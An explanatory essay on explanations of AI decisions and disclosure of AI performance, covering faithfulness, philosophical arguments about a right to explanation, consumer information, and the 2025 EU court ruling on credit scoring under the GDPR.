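# Explaining AI decisions and disclosing AI performance: what they do for people and consumers

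## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and whom it is for

An explanation of an AI decision is information about why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a particular output, such as why a bank's software turned down a loan application or why a hospital's software marked a patient as high-risk. Performance disclosure is information about how accurate or reliable such a system is, for whom and under what conditions. Laws in Europe and the United States require one or the other in settings from consumer credit to product rankings on shopping sites. These laws often aim to let people understand and challenge decisions that affect their lives, or to let consumers make choices based on true information.

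Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas found both aims in their review of EU law for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research body whose members include regulators and companies. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023; "XAI" means explainable AI) ties the explanation of single decisions mainly to people's ability to challenge those decisions, and disclosure to consumers mainly to the gap between what a company knows and what its customers know.

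*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a deliberately loose definition of an explanation: any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or the process behind it. Even an explanation that is false or that nobody understands meets this definition. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what further requirements an explanation should meet.

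### A small loan model

An invented example will help. A lender decides on loans with a formula that uses three features, a feature being one item of information about the applicant:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.2 × years in job

Income and debt are in thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores 1.0 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 8 and 2 years in her job. Her score is (0.04 × 30) − (0.10 × 8) + (0.2 × 2) = 0.8, so the lender refuses her.

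The lender here is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make decisions about people. If it bought the formula from a scoring company, that company is the developer.

### Why, and how well

Someone who has the formula and the applicant's three numbers can explain why she scored 0.8, but not whether the formula is good at predicting who will fail to repay. To find that out, the lender has to follow a large number of borrowers and compare their scores with whether they repaid. The lender can't judge the formula's accuracy from how easy it is to inspect, since even a formula that nobody understands can predict very well.

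Phillips and colleagues distinguish "explanation accuracy", whether an explanation correctly describes how a system reached its answer, from "decision accuracy", whether the answer is right. A system can have either one without the other. When their report came out in 2021, researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws a similar distinction in its guidance for organisations that use AI. *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation, including the "rationale" explanation, which covers the reasons for a decision, and the "safety and performance" explanation, which covers such things as the share of cases a model gets right. The ICO acknowledges that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for any one individual,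 which limits what performance figures can do for a person with a grievance.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) describe a hypothetical hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue from people's habits and basic health history. It rates a man named Yaojun as high risk because he is vegan. This is a reasonable pattern, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a shortage of iron often leads to fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose sufferers tend to have too much iron. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time. Knowing that figure doesn't help Yaojun argue that he belongs to the other 5%. To do that, he needs to know why the model flagged him, and he needs some medical knowledge.

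### The affected person and the user

An affected person is someone about whom an AI system makes or shapes a decision, such as Yaojun or the loan applicant. A user is someone who receives a system's output and acts on it, such as a doctor reading a risk score or a customer asking a chatbot a question. The user's main worry is whether to believe the output this time. Following AI advice when it is wrong is called overreliance, and one hope is that explanations will help users avoid it.

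People who use an explanation of an AI decision need different things from it and have different amounts of time. CERRE gives the example of a bank officer whose software flags a customer for possible money-laundering. The officer needs to know what set off the alert before sending a report to the police, and must usually judge quickly, so a short explanation is better than a long one. A person who wants to challenge a decision afterwards can spend much longer on the details. Explanations are also for auditors, judges and the engineers who build the models. Most explanation techniques began as tools for engineers debugging their own systems, and a chart that helps an engineer may mean nothing to a borrower.

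Often the user of an AI system is an intermediary between the system and the affected person. The ICO expects staff who work with an AI system to be able to give meaningful information to the people they make decisions about. An official can misuse a good prediction or recognize a bad one. Huang and Grote point out that a human intermediary makes a decision harder to challenge, because the affected person has to understand both how the system arrived at its output and what the human did with it.

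### Justification, recourse and contesting

The refused applicant might use an explanation in different ways. Huang and Grote sort the purposes of explanation into three broad kinds, and the differences between them matter in practice.

Justification concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, which depends on whether it is reliable, fair and based on considerations that a lender may properly take into account. These questions are about the model as a whole and everyone it will score, so the evidence for reliability is a track record over many cases, and explaining one refusal adds little. Ordinary applicants cannot be expected to run the tests. Huang and Grote give that job to experts and put the burden of proof on developers and deployers, with the public entitled to an assurance that somebody competent has checked. A good track record is not enough, because a model can accurately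 predict the wrong thing. One of their examples is the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs, which the costs may capture badly.

Recourse means steps a person can take to get a better decision next time. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that she would have had an interview with one more internship, and then look for an internship. Learning that she would have had an interview if she were three years younger would not help her. Someone who asks for recourse takes the decision as given and trusts that the advice matches how the model works. Huang and Grote call this a cooperative setting.

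Contesting means showing that a decision already made was wrong and should be reversed. The relationship is adversarial because the affected person suspects a mistake and has to find it, while the institution may prefer that she doesn't. Huang and Grote set the standard at evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review but not to overturn the decision.

Sometimes the most useful way to help a person contest a decision is to show them the data behind it, without explaining the model. In another of their cases, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show too high a ratio of debt to income. The simplest way to catch the error is to show her the records and ask whether they are correct. The same check would help the applicant with a recorded debt of 8 if she has paid some of it off, since the formula would have been applied correctly to a wrong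 figure.

The ICO treats challenging a decision and changing one's behaviour as two uses of the same rationale explanation, which is probably too optimistic. An explanation meant for recourse has to name features that people can change, such as debt. A common ground for contesting a decision is that it depended on something it should not have, such as race or age, which people mostly cannot change. A deployer can therefore give the affected person a true explanation that helps with one of these purposes but is no use for the other.

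### Models that people can read, and models that they cannot

Anyone who has the loan formula in front of them needs no separate explanation. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable, meaning that the model is itself the explanation. Short decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, are another example. Other models can be explained post hoc, by a separate tool applied after the model is built, often just by feeding the model inputs and observing its outputs. Two common types of post-hoc explanation are feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output, and counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

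Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation deals with one output, such as the refusal of a particular applicant. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, and CERRE likens it to the leaflet that comes with a medicine, listing doses and side effects. A reader can get a global explanation of the loan formula by looking at its weights, and a local one by putting one person's numbers through it. With larger models, a global explanation will not tell an applicant what happened in her case.

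Real models are much larger than the invented one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors. Rudin adds that if 1% of the entries on its questionnaires are wrong, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

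Many real models need explaining because their features interact, as well as because of their size. In the loan formula each feature counts the same for everybody, but in these models debt might weigh heavily against someone new in a job and hardly at all against someone with ten years' service, so no single number gives the weight of debt. Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, doubts that people can understand even a plain regression as a whole when it has hundreds of features, though they can still read its weights one at a time. A neural network may perform millions of multiplications for a single prediction, more than any human can follow.

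Whether lenders and courts need such models is disputed. CERRE warns that insisting on explainability can push organisations towards simpler models that predict less well. Rudin thinks this loss of accuracy is largely a myth when the data come as a table of meaningful features. Her best evidence is a model with three short rules that uses only age and number of past crimes, yet predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. Her argument does not extend easily to images or free text, but loan applications consist mostly of data in this tabular form, with meaningful features, so if she is right, much of the opacity in lending is avoidable. Rudin also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret, however simple it is, so the three-feature formula would be a black box to the applicant if the lender never showed it to her.

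### Faithfulness

Suppose the lender tells the applicant in a short, clear letter that it refused her because she has moved house too often, although its formula doesn't use addresses. She may well believe the letter. If she then stays at one address for three years because of it, her score won't rise as a result, and if she disputes the number of moves, she will be arguing about something that played no part in the decision.

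The letter lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Users depend on faithfulness as much as affected persons do. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a doctor may read an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and that an unfaithful explanation can lead the doctor to rely on the wrong grounds.

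The mismatch is sometimes harder to spot. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Both features are correlated with race in the data, so somebody could build a simpler model that imitates the first one's predictions quite well but includes the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." That rule would give the wrong reason for the first model's predictions. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind when it fitted its own model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

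How convincing an explanation is tells the reader little about whether it is faithful to the model's real reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call convincing explanations plausible. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge believes it shows how the model reasoned. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation.

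An explanation can be useful to people without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that is meant to highlight the words a model relied on, but instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false.

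No explanation simpler than its model can be perfectly faithful to it. Rudin therefore argues for abandoning post-hoc explanation where the stakes are high, because an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader does not know which. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of case. Their standard is more workable, but it requires a way to measure faithfulness.

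Researchers cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness directly because they cannot simply observe a complex model's decision process. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on proxies that may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that some well-known tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For explanations that pick out the important words in a text, one test keeps only those words and checks that the model's output holds up, while another deletes them and checks that the output changes. Suppose a model labels a film review negative because it contains both "dreadful" and "boring", either of which would have been enough. An explanation that names only "dreadful" does well on the first test and badly on the second, because "boring" is still there after the deletion. Shanklin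 and colleagues conclude that whoever picks a test has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. A borrower who reads that her debt was the reason for a refusal may take it to mean that the debt alone was enough for the refusal, or that she would have got the loan without the debt, and those are different claims for a lender to check.

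## The argument that people are owed an explanation

The faithfulness of a lender's explanation matters most if the lender owes its applicants an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) is an influential philosophical argument that it does. One of its cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city then fired some of the teachers it identified. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain the firings. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

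Vredenburgh compares the teachers with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and finally execute without telling him the charge. She deliberately chose an example without computers because her argument covers any institution whose rules people cannot find out, including one that keeps its files on paper.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh wants to protect people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to have a say in an institution's rules, to plan one's conduct to meet them, and to get mistakes or unfairness corrected. The last two abilities correspond roughly to recourse and contesting, and they depend on each other. For example, a teacher has little reason to spend two years working on her rating if she could not get a wrong rating fixed at the end.

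On the account that Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a right limits what decision-makers may do, so having an interest is not enough to justify one. The interest must be important, widespread and under threat. The right must protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

Vredenburgh thinks self-advocacy matters because of the kind of institutions people live under. In a hierarchy, the people at the top make the rules and have discretion in applying them, and no one person knows everything relevant to a decision. Many hierarchies are also non-voluntary, because they can coerce people or because they hand out things people can hardly do without, such as credit. She argues that such institutions are legitimate and fair only if the people subject to them can advocate for themselves. Her clearest example is punishment,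 since most people accept that a state may punish someone for breaking a rule only if that person had the chance to keep it. Another is fair competition for jobs, where candidates who cannot discover the criteria are at a disadvantage against those who can.

The argument therefore doesn't give people a right to know why a streaming service suggested a film, because the stakes are too low. But it can apply even to systems that work well. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) points out that an opaque system could be reliable, fair and trusted and still leave people unable to tell how they might affect its outcomes, a problem that a lender can't fix by making its model more accurate.

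### What the institution would have to tell people

Vredenburgh determines what the right to explanation covers by asking what people would do with the information. To plan, they need a causal explanation, which combines the institution's rules with facts about what generally produces the results those rules reward. In lending, those facts would be about what tends to make people able to repay.

To explain what would have changed the model's output, the lender in the loan example would tell the applicant that she would have got her loan with a debt of 6 instead of 8. Vredenburgh's causal explanation would instead describe how borrowers in general become able to repay, and which of those ways the lender's rules favour. One advantage of the causal explanation is that it encourages people to become better borrowers, whereas a list of the model's inputs might only encourage them to improve those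 inputs. The disadvantage is that the applicant doesn't learn how close she came to getting the loan.

Vredenburgh argues that to challenge a decision, people need a "normative explanation", which gives the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. She tests this claim on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied in 2012 and 2013 for low-skill jobs he was qualified for. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

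Behm never got an explanation, and the complaint went ahead on the evidence alone, so his case looks like a counterexample. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that doing so is questionable. Such evidence is therefore useful mainly to people who already know what is wrong with the practice it reveals.

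The reply shows why a bare fact is often not enough for the person who receives it. Her theory of rights also requires that an explanation protect people better than the alternatives, and the reply gives less support for that. If a regulator had evaluated the personality test and banned it, Behm and everyone like him would have been better off without having to understand an explanation.

### The cost of explaining

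The objection Vredenburgh takes most seriously is about the burden of providing explanations. A short, general explanation is easy to provide but may leave out what a particular person needs. An explanation written for that person would be more useful, but the institution would have to collect a lot of data about her and document every detail of its decisions.

She argues that institutions owe people the high-level rules and free access to experts who can help them use those rules. She supports this with an Australian system for finding people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no income and rightly claimed benefits. Once public campaigns had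 explained the method, people could get mistaken debts corrected without any details of how the system had handled their own case.

This example favours Vredenburgh's argument because the whole fault lay in one simple rule. A complex model may have no simple rule that holds for everybody, so a high-level description of it could be wrong about the person reading it. Vredenburgh suggests using explainability tools to extract approximate rules from such models, and thinks this makes an algorithm's decisions easier to explain than an official's. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation applies here, because a person reading the explanation cannot tell whether the approximation is wrong in her case.

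Vredenburgh accepts that some systems will be hard to explain, and her response depends on what they are used to decide. If a system imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, and the people affected have no opportunity to learn how to comply, the institution should not use it. If it distributes benefits people compete for, rougher explanations may be enough, as long as they leave all the competitors equally well placed.

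### Planning a life

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue more narrowly that people have little reason to make long-term plans if they cannot count on some way around refusals such as a denied loan. They imagine someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. Refusing the loan upsets the whole plan.

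One setback can lead to others. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a study of people in New Jersey whose driving licences the state had suspended, often for reasons unrelated to safe driving. Of these people, 42% said they had lost their jobs, and 45% of those who lost a job could not find another.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe recourse as a "robust" good, an idea they take from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A friend not only helps you today but would also help if things went badly. Similarly, recourse is valuable partly because people know in advance that they could put a bad decision right. It therefore benefits even people whom no lender ever refuses, which Vredenburgh's cases of fired teachers and rejected applicants do not show. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also offer an argument from human dignity, which on Kant's view involves the capacity to set goals and direct one's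 own life. They argue that recourse protects this capacity.

If an explanation is meant to help people plan, information alone will often not be enough. A student might retake courses for a year to reach the grade that a computer science department requires, then find that the department has raised it. The advice would have been worth following only if the department had honoured it. Advice can also be cruel. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a would-be pilot whose poor eyesight can be corrected only by risky surgery. Telling her so suggests that if she declines the surgery, she has only herself to blame.

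*From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) uses the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach to define good advice. Sen's approach assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be, not only by what they own or what the rules formally permit. Two people with the same resources may have different capabilities, for instance because one of them is disabled or faces discrimination. On this view, a person has recourse only if she could actually follow the advice. A lender that tells a single parent to work longer hours may not have given her recourse. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien therefore want applicants to receive several suggestions, some quick and some slow, that call for different resources. In a survey of 60 algorithms for generating such advice, only 16 required variety.

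They assume that recourse is desirable and ask what standard it should meet. Their argument does not establish a right to explanation, and they don't claim that it does. They also insist that advice differs from explanation, because an applicant can get sound advice to pay off some debt without learning that the model rejected her mostly because of her age.

### Whether human institutions do any better

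Banks refused loans before they had machine learning, and did not always explain their reasons in much detail. Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, observes that a right to explanation would require far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold algorithms to a high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that there is no good reason to require more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social policy.

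Vredenburgh has a good reply to the charge of a double standard, since her right applies to human institutions too. She also points out that the law already requires something like it in some cases. US government agencies have to publish their reasons when they propose a new rule, and British employers must give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks. But applying the right to human institutions as well would require more change. Taylor accepts that the need to overhaul banking, medicine and policing is no objection in itself, but concludes that the case for the right would have to be very strong to justify it.

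Taylor also doubts that automated systems can give people the explanations they want. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. The bank may care about this because a long history shows that someone borrows responsibly, or only because people with long histories tend to be well off. The applicant needs to know which reason applies to judge whether the refusal was fair. Taylor thinks a model can't provide that reason, and compares asking it for one to asking a cloud why it rained, since neither has reasons for what it does.

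The bank has reasons even if its model has none, because someone there chose to use borrowing history, or to let the model use whatever predicted repayment. That person can be asked to defend the choice. Taylor considers this possibility and objects that companies usually keep their reasons secret. This seems a weak objection to a right to explanation, since the right is largely meant to end that secrecy.

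Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the appeal of this. The tax authorities used a risk model to look for fraud, and *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) reports that it was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. Anyone who compared the rates could have seen the pattern, whereas an explanation of one family's case might not have revealed it. But comparing rates would not have told a family how to show that it had done nothing wrong. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy. Huang and Grote's main complaint about proposals to replace explanation is that they leave out the individual's agency.

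Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one. How rare they are is hard to know, because a mistake that only an explanation would have exposed goes uncounted when nobody gives one.

A newer objection, made by Cordasco and Véliz in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, is that requiring explanations can make decisions less accurate. They argue that an explanation useful for self-advocacy has to be true and open to independent checking. That may cause no trouble where decision-makers can state their criteria in advance. In more open-ended settings, which might include a company filling a new kind of job, decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go. Cordasco and Véliz argue that accuracy then suffers if explanations must meet this standard, whether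 people or AI systems make the decisions. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in particular settings. This objection is harder for Vredenburgh to answer than the double-standard charge, because extending the right to human decisions would make those less accurate too. It is weakest where the rules exist before the decision, as they do for welfare benefits.

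### Whether people could use an explanation

A true and complete explanation may still be no use to the person who gets it. In *A Minimalist Account of the Right to Explanation* (2025), Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo argue that interpreting explanations of algorithms takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field in question, which laypeople cannot be assumed to have. Huang and Grote describe the alternative as one in which independent institutions would establish that a model is safe, as they do for medicines.

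*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) notes that very few ordinary people have used their right to ask an organisation for the data it holds on them, and predicts that even fewer will ask for explanations. The remedy will often come too late for those who do.

This is why Vredenburgh's right to explanation includes access to free experts. She cites a pilot programme in Indiana that automated decisions about welfare eligibility. People received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate" and did not know what the phrase meant. Under the old system they could have phoned a caseworker, who would have told them which signature or document was missing. Experts who deal with many people can also notice patterns that no single applicant could see. Kyle Behm could have learned very little from one rejection, but an adviser who had met twenty applicants like him might have suspected the test.

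Huang and Grote also recommend caseworkers, but they warn that the cost will rise as caseworkers take on more of the work, and that already privileged people are better placed to exploit knowledge of how a model works. Vredenburgh argues that the cost is tolerable because most of what an expert needs to know is about the institution, not the individual case. She gives no figures, though the number of caseworkers would matter a good deal in a large welfare system. Including caseworkers makes the right she defends a right to help as much as a right to information.

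Grote and Paulo's comparison with medicines is also incomplete, because a safe medicine can still be wrong for a particular patient. Likewise, a certificate for the hospital model would not have helped Yaojun show that the model was wrong about him.

### Whether self-advocacy is the right foundation

Some philosophers who think that institutions owe people something like an explanation disagree with Vredenburgh about why. If the refused loan applicant no longer wants a loan and will never apply for one again, she has little left to advocate for, so an argument from self-advocacy gives her only a weak claim.

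Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, would start from how the lender treated her. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which cover both what they believe about a person and how they act on those beliefs, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. If the lender never properly considered her application, it wronged her whether or not she could use an explanation. Vredenburgh could reply that people mostly want proper consideration because of how the decision affects them. That may be true, but the lender still seems to have wronged the applicant who no longer cares about the money.

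In *The Right to Justification* (2025), Dishaw also looks for something more basic than self-advocacy. According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. On that view, Vredenburgh's high-level rules would not be enough. A Washington teacher who learned in general terms how IMPACT worked would still not know why the city had fired her.

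Seth Lazar's argument concerns political power. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a notice from the research group MINT, he argues that the public must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it if necessary, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. On this argument, citizens can demand an explanation of a welfare algorithm even if they have never claimed benefits. Huang and Grote treat the argument as a complement to self-advocacy. This seems right, because a voter who wants to know how a system works in general needs different information from a claimant who wants her money back.

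Vredenburgh herself does not think explanations are always the best remedy. Without an appeals process, a person who understands why she lost her benefits still can't get them back. Sometimes it would be better if people had less need to advocate for themselves. She suggests that if lenders used a range of scoring models, personalized explanations of any one model would matter less. An applicant turned down by one lender could then try another that might score her differently.

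### What buyers need to know

When people can choose between sellers, they need information to compare them. Sellers usually know more about their products than buyers do. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed how this can drive good products off the market.

Suppose that half the AI transcription programs on sale make few mistakes and half make many. Buyers would pay $100 for a good one and $40 for a bad one, but they cannot tell which is which, so they will pay no more than the average, $70. If a good program costs $80 to supply, its makers lose money and stop selling it. Only the bad programs remain, and their price falls to $40. Buyers who would have paid $90 for a good program can no longer get one.

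Disclosing performance is the direct remedy. A buyer comparing two transcription programs wants to know how often each makes mistakes. An explanation of why a program got one word wrong comes only after she has paid, and it doesn't show how often such errors happen. She also needs to know what the makers tested the programs on. Huang and Grote point out that test results are a good guide to performance in use only under certain conditions, including that the test is large enough and that real cases resemble the test cases. An error rate measured on recordings of newsreaders could badly mislead a doctor who wants to transcribe conversations in a noisy clinic.

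The consumer argument is moral as well as economic, and its moral side is close to Vredenburgh's argument. Her claim that nobody should have to spend their life mastering the institutions around them adapts an argument by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who defends US law on deceptive advertising by appeal to autonomy. If buyers can rely on what sellers tell them, they have more time for their own plans. Performance figures are well suited to saving people time, because comparing two error rates takes a minute, while contesting a decision can take months.

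Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base customers' claim to an explanation on informed consent. A customer who lets a company use her data cannot foresee everything its algorithms will do with it, so her consent depends on trusting the company. They argue that this entitles her to an explanation afterwards. Their argument is about honouring her trust after she has agreed, not about helping her choose between companies beforehand.

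The consumer argument has a serious limit in cases like the loan. The lender buys the scoring model, so accurate performance figures help the lender choose, and its interests differ from the applicant's. A lender loses money when borrowers default, but may worry much less about the reliable people it turned away. Better information about scoring models could therefore leave those people no better off.

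In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI brought the two concerns together in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Under the first requirement, human agency and oversight, the group asks that users know enough to understand and interact with AI systems, be able to make informed, autonomous decisions about them, and, where possible, be able to assess or challenge them. A customer deciding whether to trust a chatbot needs to be informed, while a borrower refused a loan needs to be able to challenge the system. The guidelines call both of them "users", though the borrower may never have used the system that scored her. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, refer instead to the people a system affects. The EU's AI Act addresses the two concerns in separate provisions. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe one that requires instructions on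 the capabilities and limitations of high-risk systems, and another that entitles people to explanations of decisions with significant consequences for them.

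## A refused phone contract and the European right to an explanation

The AI Act's right to an explanation is the newest of three such rights in EU law. The oldest is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that it did, in a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

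### A score that did not match the refusal

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer identified only as CK. A phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with her because an automated credit check had rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had carried out the check.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it owed her nothing beyond what it had already sent, which was a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at her score.

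The score showed that CK had very good credit standing, yet the phone operator had refused her a contract on the grounds that she could not afford €10 a month. A court in Vienna later saw clear signs that the scoring company's information was factually wrong. If it was, CK could have understood all of it and still not learned why she was refused.

The 2019 ruling was final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent CK nothing new. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, still decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged that decision too, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed at least the personal data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different people get the same value. For the small loan model,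 that would mean the applicant's income, debt and years in her job, the formula with its three weights, and a note if the lender treated, say, all debts between 5 and 10 alike.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check what she was told, which would require the company to add a list of the scores the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers. The list would involve other people's data and the company's secrets, so the Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

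### Whether the GDPR contained the right

The doubt came from how the GDPR was drafted. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. The words "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps judges interpret the law but is not binding. Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, requires companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

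In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that these provisions give people a right to be informed about how a system works in general, but not to have a particular decision explained. One of their arguments was that the same phrase about "the logic involved" occurs in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what companies must tell people around the time they collect personal data, when there is usually no decision to explain. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, and that someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know enough about it to do so. On their reading, the articles amount to a right to explanation even though they don't use the word "explanation".

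Some governments acted before the question was settled. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, note that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into their national laws. National courts were often more cautious. According to Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, an appeal court in Amsterdam held that companies need only disclose the weights that factors carry across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled similarly. Disclosing only these weights would do no harm with the loan formula, but it could mislead people about a more complex model. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight overall, but credit history decided one person's case.

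The Court of Justice took the same view as Selbst and Powles, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case. It relied partly on the wording of the GDPR in different languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to the information's importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It relied mainly on the purpose of the right, since people cannot properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

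The Court tied the right to contesting decisions and checking that a company uses personal data lawfully. Vredenburgh also wanted explanations to help people plan their lives around the rules, an interest the Court did not rely on.

### When a score counts as a decision

The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had refused CK a contract, and this could have defeated her claim. An affected person gets no explanation from either company if the scoring agency says it only supplies a number and decides nothing, and the company that buys the number says it doesn't know how the agency worked it out.

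The Court had dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The agency therefore owes the explanation. The Court had paused CK's case until it decided SCHUFA. The Vienna judges did not withdraw their questions afterwards, because the ruling did not cover what an explanation must contain.

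The test leaves room for argument. A bank that rejects everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it, but a bank whose staff overrule the score in a third of cases perhaps does not. An applicant cannot easily find out which kind of bank she is dealing with, because that is part of the explanation she would be asking for.

### What the company has to explain

Under the 2025 judgment, a company that used someone's personal data to reach a result must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from giving one. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person should understand which of her data the company used and how.

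The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A general account of how credit scoring works would not meet it, nor would an account of a calculation that played no part in the refusal. The Court applied this to CK's two conflicting results. If Dun & Bradstreet never sent her the profile it had prepared for the phone operator, she can demand it under her ordinary right to see her data. If that profile differs from the one she received, the company must explain how it produced the one prepared for the operator.

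The Court also ruled that a company can't comply merely by sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An explanation can still include a formula. A lender whose model has only three features could probably send its formula with a few sentences of comment, but the formula for a model with hundreds of features would be useless to nearly every applicant. The drawback of the ruling is that an expert working for CK could have used the formula to check what the company told her, but can't do so with a short explanation in plain words.

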